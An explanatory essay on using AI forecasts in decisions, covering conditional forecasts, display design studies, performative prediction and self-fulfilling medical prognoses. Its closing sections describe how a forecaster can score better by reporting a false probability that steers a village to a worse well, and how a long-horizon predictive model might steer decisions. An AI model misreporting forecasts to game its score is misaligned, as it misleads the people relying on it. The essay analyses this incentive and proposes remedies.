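Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

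Even a good answer to a conditional question can mislead a planner because of confounding. For example, if crews clamp only sound pipes, clamped pipes may fail less often even if clamping has no effect. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, documentation from the forecasting company FutureSearch, tells customers to use a separate function for choices they control, because the effect of a choice is a causal question.

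Another approach is to forecast every combination of the relevant background conditions and then change only the action. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something like this, but that there are no known studies of how well it works.

Forecasters can also look up public information about public questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which an AI forecaster's Brier score became 3.6 times worse without access to search. There is no news coverage of a pipe under a side street and no market price on whether it will leak, so that information has to come from the company's own records.

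Similar forecasts can also lead to very different decisions. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), Ding, Guo and Xu gave four AI models a virtual $100 to bet on each of the 104 matches of the football World Cup. All four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market, but their returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. Some of that spread is luck, since a few long-odds bets can decide the total over 104 matches. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which describes a way to combine language models' forecasts with those from other sources, cautions that its improvements are in accuracy, not in the quality of decisions.

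A high place on a leaderboard is therefore a good reason to try a system. The water company could run it alongside its planners for a year without showing them the forecasts, and choose between clamps and replacements at random where either would do. It could then compare the system's scores for each repair with the scores from always predicting the past leak rate for that type of pipe.

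## Presenting predicted outcomes and testing whether people decide better

A planner at the water company could read an accurate forecast about a leaking pipe and still choose the wrong repair. She could also follow a wrong forecast because it looked precise. How a system presents its forecasts may affect how likely both mistakes are, and a builder can measure the effect only by testing the display on people.

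In another invented example, a ferry company's duty manager decides at six each morning what to do about the 8:00 crossing. Today the wind is strong, and the company's system shows him this table.

| Option | Chance that a passenger gets hurt | Passengers who arrive today | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail at 8:00 | 2% | 240 | None |
| Wait until noon | 0.5% | 200 | £3,000 |
| Cancel | None | 0 | £11,000 |

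### Four design choices

The designer could have marked one row as recommended. That would have saved the manager time, but he might have read only that row. Somebody at the company would also have had to decide in advance how many pounds a small risk of injury is worth. Without a recommendation, the manager makes that judgement himself every morning.

The designer also had to decide how many options to show. With only one row, the manager has nothing to compare, but each extra row takes time to read. Listing an option can also influence the decision, because a manager who hadn't thought of waiting until noon may now consider it.

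The table gives absolute probabilities. The system could instead have told him that sailing at 8:00 makes an injury four times as likely as waiting does. But that would also be true if the risks were 0.002% and 0.0005%, so it wouldn't help him judge whether waiting is worth £3,000. Calling the trip "riskier than most winter crossings" would have the same problem.

Finally, the table doesn't show how uncertain the 2% is. The designer could add a range, such as 1% to 4%, or print doubtful figures in a paler colour. A sentence such as "The wind gauge on the outer pier has sent no data since Monday" may be more useful than either, because the manager can phone the pier.

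### The transparency model

The Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency (SAT) model of Chen, Procci and colleagues divides the contents of an agent's display into three levels:

- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes, such as sailing at noon.
- Level 2 is the agent's reasoning, including constraints and trade-offs. For example, the wind should drop by 11:00, and the crew can work until 18:00.
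- Level 3 is what the agent expects to happen, including the predicted consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty of both.

The levels follow Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means, and project what will happen next. A pilot who sees three enemy aircraft has to work out what they are doing before she can predict whether they will attack.

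Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator who is short of time may not need all three levels, only the proposed action and its projected outcome. Bhaskara (2017) describes this suggestion in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, and notes that nobody had tested it.

### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) objects to decision-support tools making recommendations at all. He compares two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against that option and any alternative you mention, but never tells you what to choose. Most decision-support tools behave like Bluster, and Miller proposes building tools that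 behave like Prudence, an approach he calls *evaluative AI*.

Suppose the ferry manager tells such a tool he would like to sail at 8:00. The tool lists the evidence for sailing then, such as 240 passengers arriving on time and 40 earlier crossings in similar wind without an injury. It also lists the evidence against, such as the 2% risk and a forecast of stronger gusts at 9:00. He then asks about noon and gets the same kind of list.

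An outcome report without a recommendation is close to Miller's design, and the report's forecasts can serve as some of the evidence. The main difference is that Miller's decision-maker controls which options the tool discusses. If the manager never thinks of waiting until noon, the tool won't discuss it, so such a tool should also be able to suggest options.

Miller's argument rests partly on psychological studies suggesting that experts use intuition to arrive at a few likely options and then look for evidence for and against each one. A recommendation can interrupt this process by fixing their attention on one answer. Explaining the recommendation may not help, because many people don't engage with explanations.

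There is weaker evidence that removing or delaying a recommendation improves decisions. Miller cites experiments by Buçinca and others that used *cognitive forcing*, such as making people decide before they saw the system's recommendation. People followed wrong recommendations slightly less often, but their overall performance did not improve significantly, and they liked these versions least. Yet when Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. People may therefore like the idea of Prudence but dislike the effort of using a system that works that way.

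Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. The ferry manager probably doesn't need it on a calm morning.

### Agents that display more than a plan

One of the most encouraging results comes from an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), which Bhaskara describes in detail. Participants directed unmanned vehicles on missions, and an agent offered a preferred Plan A and an alternative Plan B. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, and the agent's preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight.

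| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by the ratio of five right plans to three wrong ones. Someone who accepted every Plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time, and participants did better than that even with the simplest display. The fuller displays did not slow them down or increase the workload they reported.

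Adding uncertainty barely changed how often people accepted right plans, but it made them reject wrong plans 14 percentage points more often. The display used statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", which named something the operator could consider. The result is good evidence for including a "Not known" column in an outcome report. It provides little evidence about the rest of the report, because the third display did not add a forecast of what each plan would achieve.

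Two studies of the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot vehicle that travels with a group of soldiers, added forecasts to the robot's display. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored the robot, 15 with each of three displays. The first showed the current state of its battery and other resources. The second added a map of zones that helped or hindered the robot, such as areas of difficult terrain. The third added a forecast of the resources the robot would have left at the end of its route, and showed which zones were uncertain.

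The students repeatedly answered eight questions during six routes. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, they answered correctly 31% of the time with the simplest display, 86% with the zones, and 79% with both zones and forecasts. The simplest display didn't contain the answer, so a low score was expected. Boyce and colleagues found no significant difference in awareness between the other two displays.

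However, the eight questions were about matters such as which resources were currently in good condition and which hazard the robot had last passed through. None was about what resources the robot would have at the end. A forecast could hardly have helped people answer them, so the experiment was a poor test of whether forecasts are useful.

In *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016), participants were most aware of the situation when the display added predicted outcomes to the robot's plan and reasoning. According to Bhaskara, they did better both on questions about the robot's reasoning and on questions about its future. When a fourth display also showed uncertainty, their scores were not significantly better than with the simpler displays.

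The forecasts improved participants' awareness, but this may be partly because they could read the answer off the screen. Participants also only watched the robot and did not have to decide whether it should take a different route, so the study can't show that the forecasts would have led to a better route.

When people did have to choose a route, a forecast sometimes made their results worse. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and others (2015) in which participants guided a team of soldiers and a robot while trying to save fuel and battery power. Explaining the routes reduced fuel use. Adding a bar chart of how each route would affect the mission's total resources increased fuel use again, although battery use did not differ.

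More information can also take longer to absorb. In an experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues, 34 ship navigators became more aware of the situation when a system displayed more information, but they needed longer to understand the information. On a ship that is about to collide, the extra time could cancel out the benefit.

Of two 2017 papers covering overlapping sets of experiments, Bhaskara's review fits the results better. It concluded that showing an agent's reasoning usually helped, but that adding predicted outcomes or uncertainty did not reliably improve performance further. The other paper, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, is by the model's developers, Chen, Barnes and colleagues. It reported that operators consistently performed better as agents became more transparent, a more confident conclusion than these results support.

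### Showing people what an agent expects

Reward decomposition divides an agent's expected reward into types, so a display can show a bar for each type of reward under each action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether these bars help people understand an agent. In the study, 124 university students with no AI training watched an agent play a simple strategy game. The agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The students predicted its choice, saw what it did, and then saw reward bars, saliency maps of the features that mattered to the agent, both, or neither.

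At the end, each student described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the students who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues also found a significant difference between all the students who saw the bars and all those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.086).

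The bars also helped some students find a fault. The agent predicted heavy losses from attacking friendly units, even though it almost never attacked them, because its values still reflected its random moves during training. Eight students noticed that these predictions were too pessimistic, and all eight had seen the bars. This is one of the few direct signs that people without training can recognise a wrong forecast, although most students who saw the bars did not mention the fault.

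Understanding the agent in general did not make its next move easier to predict. No group got better at predicting over the session. At three of the 14 decision points, the students with both explanations made the worst predictions and those with neither made the best. One student who had both wrote, "It was confusing all around." The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

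COViz, a method by Amitai and colleagues, shows the path that follows an agent's chosen action next to the path that would follow a different one. The researchers tested how well people could work out an agent's preferences from these paths, from reward decomposition, or from both. Combining the two significantly improved people's performance.

These experiments go further than the 82-person survey by van der Waa and colleagues, which measured only which kind of explanation people preferred. But someone who can describe an agent accurately may still approve the wrong action. A builder has to let people approve or reject actions to test whether the display prevents such mistakes.

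### Two studies of doctors

In a vignette trial, doctors read written descriptions of patients and say what they would do. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 51 American cancer specialists read about three people with advanced lung cancer. They estimated each patient's life expectancy and decided whether to refer the patient to palliative care and whether to discuss the patient's wishes for future care. They then saw a forecast from an imaginary algorithm and answered again.

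The trial compared three forecast formats. The absolute format gave a range, such as 18 to 24 months. The relative format compared the patient with the doctor's other patients, for example by calling the prognosis poor. The third format gave both. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a third of the value from their updated version of a published index.

| Format | Accurate estimates | Change from 54.9% without a forecast (95% confidence interval) |
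|---|---|---|
| Relative | 56.8% | +2.0 points (−11.1 to 15.0) |
| Absolute | 82.3% | +27.4 points (16.8 to 38.1) |
| Both | 88.2% | +33.4 points (23.9 to 42.8) |

This result supports giving absolute figures, but the trial's design favoured them. The algorithm's ranges were always right because the researchers had centred them on the index. For a patient with an expected 21 months, any estimate from 14 to 28 months counted as accurate, so a doctor could be accurate just by repeating the algorithm's range of 18 to 24 months. The trial did not show what would have happened if the range had been wrong.

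After seeing the forecasts, the doctors changed only 1.3% of their recommendations about discussing future care and 0.7% of those about palliative care. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have anchored on the answers they had just given. They also point out that guidelines supported both steps for all three patients. A doctor who already planned to follow the guidelines had no reason to change a recommendation after seeing a different survival estimate.

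A simpler reason may be that the doctors received a forecast of how long a patient was likely to live, not of how palliative care would change the patient's remaining months. They needed a forecast of that change to decide whether to refer the patient. A system can therefore improve people's predictions without helping them decide, if it predicts something that doesn't depend on the decision.

The forecasts in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) did depend on the decision. The researchers observed six intensive-care teams at work, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while treating four patients on paper. All four had sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. Each doctor had AI support for three of the patients, with a different display each time.

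In two of the seven displays, a doctor could select a treatment plan and see the patient's risk of dying or of later needing drugs to raise blood pressure under that plan. A model had found the 100 most similar patients in a hospital's records, and the display showed the outcomes of those who had received the same plan. If fewer than ten of them had received it, the display gave no recommendation.

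Some doctors used these risks to choose between two treatments that both seemed reasonable. Others were reassured when the risks were the same. One concluded, "It sounds like you could have done anything here", and kept to the usual treatment. But when a forecast favoured a plan that made no medical sense to the doctors, they mostly ignored the forecast and justified their own plan.

The doctors may have been right to do so. For two very ill patients, the displays predicted the best outcome from giving no fluids or blood-pressure drugs. Past patients who received neither had probably been less ill, in ways that the model's measure of similarity did not fully capture. The same confounding made the hospital's drug for infections look harmful. The doctors' medical knowledge protected them from being misled, but a person without such knowledge would have had only the display to rely on.

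Just mentioning a treatment made doctors more likely to consider it. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those decided to give them. Only one of the six doctors without AI support considered them. The study could not show whether diuretics were the best choice. Sivaraman and colleagues aimed to describe how information influences reasoning, and left measuring decision quality to later work.

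The doctors disagreed about which outcomes mattered. One thought death was the right outcome to predict for these patients, while another was thinking about how to get them off blood-pressure drugs. Some also wanted the displays to leave out plans that no reasonable doctor would choose. A list of options strongly steers attention, so designers should agree on the options with users as carefully as they agree on the outcomes.

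### A direct comparison in peer-to-peer lending

The most relevant experiment for a builder of outcome reports is a pilot study, because it compares predicted outcomes with another common kind of explanation. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people recruited online to decide whether to lend money to strangers. Participants did not need lending experience.

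The applications came from Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with individual lenders. Each listed six facts, including the borrower's income and credit score, the interest rate and the size of the loan. A model trained on the company's past loans recommended lending or refusing. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three displays:

- the recommendation only
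- the recommendation with feature importance, a percentage for how much each of the six facts mattered to the model
- the recommendation with predicted outcomes, the expected financial result of lending and of refusing

Participants practiced on three applications, one of which had a wrong recommendation, and then all decided on the same 12 applications. The model's recommendation was right for eight of the 12 and wrong for four, two to lend and two to refuse. Participants earned $1.50 plus 4 cents for each correct decision, and they didn't find out while deciding on the 12 whether they had been right.

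| Display | Followed right recommendations | Followed wrong recommendations | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 80% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| With feature importance | 82% | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| With predicted outcomes | 84% | 70.9% | 65.5% |

(The 80% and 82% follow from the figures to their right.)

People who saw predicted outcomes followed wrong recommendations about nine percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. On average, they followed 2.8 of the four wrong recommendations instead of 2.5. Showing feature importance made almost no difference.

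Even so, the result is only tentative evidence that predicted outcomes increase reliance on wrong advice, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). With about 40 people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from −2 to 19 percentage points. The true effect could be large enough to justify not using the display or too small to matter. A study would need about 115 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference. Jakubik and colleagues call their findings preliminary and planned a main study.

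The increase came mainly from forecasts of a loss. When the display predicted a negative return on a loan, people followed the recommendation 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the same kind of recommendation in the group with no explanation and 68.4% in the group with feature importance (p = 0.08). Forecasts of a gain had little effect. The researchers had expected this from prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. If a larger study confirms this result, designers should be especially careful with forecasts of a loss, since a wrong one could make people turn down a good option.

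None of the three groups did noticeably better than if they had followed every recommendation, which would have been right 66.7% of the time. People overrode some of the wrong recommendations, but they also overrode about as many right ones. Those shown predicted outcomes, for example, overrode on average 1.2 of the four wrong recommendations and 1.3 of the eight right ones.

The predicted outcomes gave people no independent way to check the recommendation. The model recommended whichever option had the better predicted result, so anyone who believed the predictions had to agree with the recommendation, and when the recommendation was wrong, the predictions were wrong in the same direction. A report with several outcomes, such as the ferry company's report of injuries, arrivals and costs, leaves people more room for judgement, but the pilot did not test whether it would have the same effect.

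The display gave no probabilities, no range and no statement of the model's uncertainty. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, information about uncertainty did the most to help people reject bad advice. Feature importance was also a weak comparison because it described the model as a whole. The percentages were the same for every borrower, so they couldn't reveal an odd reason for refusing a particular loan.

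Every participant also saw a recommendation, so the pilot can't show what people would have done with predicted outcomes alone. That comparison matters most for evaluative AI. No group decided without AI either, so the pilot also can't show how often people would have made the same mistakes by themselves.

Nobody can observe what a rejected loan would have earned, so the researchers judged decisions against estimated returns. Some of the recommendations they counted as wrong might have turned out well. This affects all three groups equally, but it means the 66% may not reflect people's real skill at lending.

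The pilot's main result is not established, but it is reason enough for builders not to deploy a display of predicted outcomes on the assumption that people will notice when the forecasts are wrong.

### Why the results conflict

Many of these experiments added several kinds of information at once. Bhaskara's review covers work by groups led by Mercado, Selkowitz, Stowers and Wright. Each group started with a basic display, added the agent's reasoning, and then added something else. Bhaskara calls the last addition "high transparency" for all four groups, although each group added something different.

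| Experiment | What "high transparency" added |
|---|---|
| Mercado and others | What the agent was uncertain about |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Predicted outcomes |
| Stowers and others | The predicted success of each plan |
| Wright and others (2015) | The effect of each route on total resources |
| Wright and others (2016) | How old the agent's information was |

An average over the five would not describe the effect of any one thing. The experiments also can't show the effect of presenting predicted outcomes without the agent's reasoning, because each display kept everything from the simpler ones. Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the kinds of explanation separately and together.

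The same confusion affects research on explanations. Sivaraman and colleagues discuss two experiments that reached opposite conclusions about whether people do better with important features or similar past cases. The labels "features" and "examples" did not describe what helped people in these experiments. In one, the past cases included whether the AI had been right about them. In the other, people saw only one similar case, while the important feature was a highlighted area of an X-ray that drew their eyes to the right place.

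Studies also measure different things, and trust is the measure most likely to mislead, because the display people trust most may not be the one that helps them decide best. In a 2016 experiment by Wright and others, participants chose whether to follow an agent's advice about rerouting a convoy. Those who saw the agent's reasoning accepted wrong advice least often but gave the agent the lowest trust scores. When the display also gave the age of the information, both trust and acceptance of wrong advice rose.

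High trust is desirable only when it is warranted. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A study can't measure this if the system is never wrong, as in the trial with cancer specialists, or if people never make a decision, as in the studies of the robot squad member.

### A minimal test

The ferry company could test its table on about 24 simulated mornings before relying on it for real crossings. The test needs four groups, to separate the effect of the forecasts from the effect of a recommendation.

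| | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | Weather and bookings only | Weather and bookings, with one option marked |
| Forecasts | Weather, bookings and the table | The same, with one row of the table marked |

The company should assign people to the groups at random and keep everything else on the screen the same. If it later wants to test a "Not known" column, it should add the column to only one version of the table.

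**Wrong forecasts.** The forecasts are accurate on 18 of the mornings. On the other six, the researchers change them so that a bad option looks best. The table understates the danger on three of these mornings, for example by giving a 0.2% risk of injury instead of 2%, and overstates it on the other three. The weather report should contain a clue to each error, such as a gale warning, because without one people could spot the error only by luck.

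Mornings with wrong forecasts may also happen to be harder. The researchers should therefore prepare two versions of each morning, one with an accurate forecast and one with a wrong forecast, and vary who gets which. They should tell everyone before the test that the system can make mistakes, and afterwards which forecasts were false. Six errors in 24 is probably far more than the real system would make, so people may become more suspicious of the forecasts than they would be at work. The company can reduce this effect by adding more mornings with accurate forecasts, though this makes the test longer.

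The company has to establish the right answer for each morning before the test starts. Past records show only the outcome of the option somebody chose, so the company needs a simulator or a panel of experienced captains who know the true risks. It should leave out mornings on which the captains disagree.

**Measures.** Four results are essential:

- how often people choose the option that the system favours when the system is right
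- how often they choose it when the system is wrong
- how often they choose the right option overall, compared both with people who have no AI support and with following the system every time
- how much their mistakes would cost in injuries, missed arrivals and money

Interpreting the second result requires the group with no AI support. Suppose 60% of people who see a wrong forecast choose the bad option it favours. If 40% would have chosen that option anyway, the forecast misled about 20 people in 100, not 60.

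The researchers should also record how long each decision takes. They can ask about trust, but should not use the answers to decide which display is best.

If the results varied as much as in the lending pilot, the company would need about 115 people per group to detect a nine-point difference between two groups, or 460 people across the four displays. Few ferry companies have that many managers. The company could test fewer people by having each person use all four displays in a random order, although what people learn from one display may affect how they use the next. It could also run the large test with volunteers and then check the main result on its own staff.

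The company should set a rule for whether to use the display before it sees the results, because a display can help on some mornings and do harm on others. In the lending pilot, people shown predicted outcomes followed right recommendations about 4 percentage points more often than people shown only a recommendation, and wrong ones about 9 points more often. If those differences were real and stayed the same, showing predicted outcomes would increase the share of right decisions whenever the model was wrong less than about 30% of the time. With a model that was wrong 10% of the time, that share would rise by just under 3 percentage points.

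That calculation treats all mistakes as equal. For the ferry company, an unnecessary wait until noon costs £3,000, while sailing into a gale could injure someone. The company might therefore reject a display that led to more right decisions overall if it made managers more likely to sail on dangerous mornings.

An afternoon's test also can't show how managers will use the table after a year of accurate forecasts. By then they may have stopped reading it closely, as people do with frequent approval prompts. To check for this, the company can give its managers a practice morning every few weeks that includes a wrong forecast, and record how many notice it.

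## Handling forecasts that change what people do

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. A ferry company's wind forecast has no effect on the wind, but if the company announces that the noon crossing will be full, some passengers will travel another day, and the boat may leave half empty. A performative prediction can also be self-fulfilling. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

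Economists discussed forecasts that change people's behavior long before machine learning. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued that any widely read economic forecast would invalidate itself. Other scholars replied that a forecast can equal the outcome it causes, as long as a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Suppose a website publishes the chance that a concert will sell out. People hurry to buy tickets for a show that looks popular, so the true chance is 60% plus a fifth of the published figure. A forecast of 75% is then correct, because 60 + 15 = 75. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable*. The website can find it by retraining, which here means updating the forecast to match the share of concerts that sold out. If it publishes 70%, 74% sell out. If it then publishes 74%, 74.8% sell out,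 and the figures settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this if outcomes react weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex, as squared error is here.

Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always make accurate predictions efficiently, even when the predictions influence the outcome, but also showed that these predictions are often undesirable.

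### How a harmful forecast can look accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical medical example. A hospital treats all its patients with end-stage cancer with radiotherapy, which has side effects. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so these were the patients it was helping.

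The table adds invented figures, for 100 patients of each kind.

| Tumour | Model's forecast of survival | Survival when everyone is treated | Survival under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's *AUC*, a common measure of performance, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. It rises because the new rule has widened the gap between the two groups.

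van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when this happens in a simple setting, with one yes-or-no treatment, outcome and patient characteristic. Their result has three conditions:

- Before the model arrived, doctors treated everyone or nobody.
- Afterwards, treatment depends on the forecast.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

If the hospital then reserves a treatment for patients with good forecasts, and the treatment makes nobody's outcome worse, the AUC can't fall. The new rule is harmful if one group loses a treatment that was helping it or starts getting one that hurts it.

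| Who gets treatment under the new rule | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good forecasts | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

In the last row, for example, a drug that prevents heart attacks in high-risk patients brings their heart attack rate closer to everyone else's, so the model separates the groups less well and its AUC falls. If a hospital withdrew the model for that reason, heart attacks would rise again.

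Few hospitals could apply this table directly, because doctors have usually treated some patients and not others before a hospital introduces a model. The table is still a good reason not to judge a model by its AUC alone.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, the model either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would show that 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, where the model forecast 40%. Retraining the model on the new records to correct this would lower its forecast for these patients to 20%. That would seem an even better reason to withhold radiotherapy, and every later check would show the forecast to be accurate.

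Such a rule can also stay in use after the facts behind it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model used to deny ECMO, a form of life support, to patients whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%. If ECMO improves, nobody notices that these patients could now benefit, because none of them receives it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Doing so leaves fewer records to learn from, and possibly none for a group that doctors have stopped treating.

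An outcome report would have avoided the radiotherapy mistake because it gives a forecast for each action. The row for a fast-growing tumour would have shown 40% survival with treatment and 20% without. Both figures stay correct when the hospital changes its rule. But a report can still affect the outcome in ways its rows don't cover, for example if nurses check less often on a patient with a poor forecast.

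A hospital should therefore track patient outcomes and who gets which treatment, as well as the model's accuracy. Like van Geloven and colleagues, van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a randomised trial of the model's use.

### Evidence from cardiac arrest

Doctors' forecasts can be self-fulfilling too. Many patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest die because doctors expect a poor recovery and withdraw life support. Nobody then learns whether those patients would have woken up.

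In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths from one registry, usually with three or four experts per case. Some patients had died after doctors withdrew life support. Others had died from organ failure or another arrest, and doctors might have held back some of their treatments. The experts estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if full treatment had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases (64%), and all the experts who reviewed the case did so in 227 (16%). At least one expert put it at 10% or more in 203 cases (14%).

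The 64% figure depends on a low threshold and on the most hopeful expert in each group. Nobody can check these estimates, since the patients are dead. The study still shows that doctors can't safely count all these deaths as confirmation of a poor prognosis.

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026), a German study, provides some evidence on the other side. It followed 101 patients who were still in a coma three days after their arrest and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 68 had died or had a serious disability, including every patient with at least two unfavourable results on the standard tests within 14 days. Single tests were less reliable. Five of 29 tested patients who later did well had lacked basic eye reflexes in the first week.

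Some forecasts of very poor outcomes therefore seem to be correct even when doctors don't act on them early. However, the study's 101 patients are too few to rule out rare exceptions, and doctors and families knew the test results.

### When a wrong forecast earns a better score

In all these cases, the forecaster was trying to be accurate. But a forecaster may gain by being inaccurate if people choose an action based on its forecasts and then score only the forecast for that action.

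Suppose a village can afford to drill one well. Drilling finds water with probability 0.6 at site A and 0.1 at site B. A forecaster knows both probabilities, and the village drills at the site with the higher forecast. It then pays the forecaster more for a lower squared error.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Village drills at | Chance of water | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
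| 0.60 | 0.10 | A | 60% | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | B | 10% | 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 |

The forecaster expects a better score from reporting 0.05 for site A, which sends the village to the worse site. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but here the forecaster also influences which forecast the village will test. An honest forecast of probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. The forecaster therefore expects a better score when the village chooses a site where the result is almost certain, even if that site is almost certainly dry.

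The village can't discover the problem from its records, because they contain no result for A. If many villages use the same forecaster, about 10% of the wells at sites like B will reach water, as forecast.

Changing the scoring rule can't fully solve this if the village always follows the forecasts. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about every option when the forecasts fully determine the choice.

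### Which AI systems have this incentive

A human consultant could work out that understating A is advantageous. Training may also reward an AI system for understating A, depending on where the training data comes from.

Suppose developers train a system on the records of 10,000 old wells. Each village has already chosen its site, so no forecast can change the choice. The system gets the lowest expected error by forecasting the true probability, so training doesn't reward it for understating the probability for A.

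In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss how people could safely use large language models as predictors of this kind. They assume that training produces a *myopic* model, which always makes the best prediction it can and never makes a worse one now to make later predictions easier. They also list the possibility that training produces an agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run. Such a model might start to steer decisions once people used its forecasts, even though nothing in its training had rewarded steering.

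Retraining on new results doesn't directly reward a model for steering people, because each round treats the latest records as fixed. The concert website's forecast, for example, moves towards an accurate 75%. But if the developers try out 20 versions with real customers and keep the one with the lowest Brier score, they will choose one that publishes 83%. About 77% of its concerts sell out, so it scores 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the version that publishes 75%. The exaggerated forecast makes the result more predictable, which lowers the score by more than the exaggeration raises it. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest error after its own influence *performatively optimal*, and show that it can differ from the stable one.

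Reinforcement learning from live scores creates the same incentive. To avoid it, a builder should train on results that the system's forecasts couldn't have influenced, and shouldn't choose between versions by their live scores alone.

Training on past data has a separate weakness, confounding, which can affect even an honest system. Hubinger and colleagues point out that language models condition on observations, which can change what they infer about the past. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably already there yesterday. Similarly, if a prompt states that the village drilled at B, the model may infer that somebody had seen a spring there, and so overestimate the chance of water.

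### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to choose at random occasionally and weight the scores, as the water company could with its repairs. The village could drill at the site with the higher forecast 90% of the time and at the other site 10% of the time, then divide the forecaster's squared error at the drilled site by the probability of drilling there. The forecaster's average penalty is then the sum of its average squared errors at both sites, whichever one the village prefers. Honest forecasts give a penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while reporting 0.05 for A raises it to 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63.

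This idea is central to research on *decision markets*, in which traders bet on the result of each possible action and the organiser uses the prices to choose one. Chen and Kash worked out which scoring rules reward honest forecasts for any way of choosing an action, including at random. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes dividing the score by the probability of the chosen action, and its method requires every action to have some chance of being chosen.

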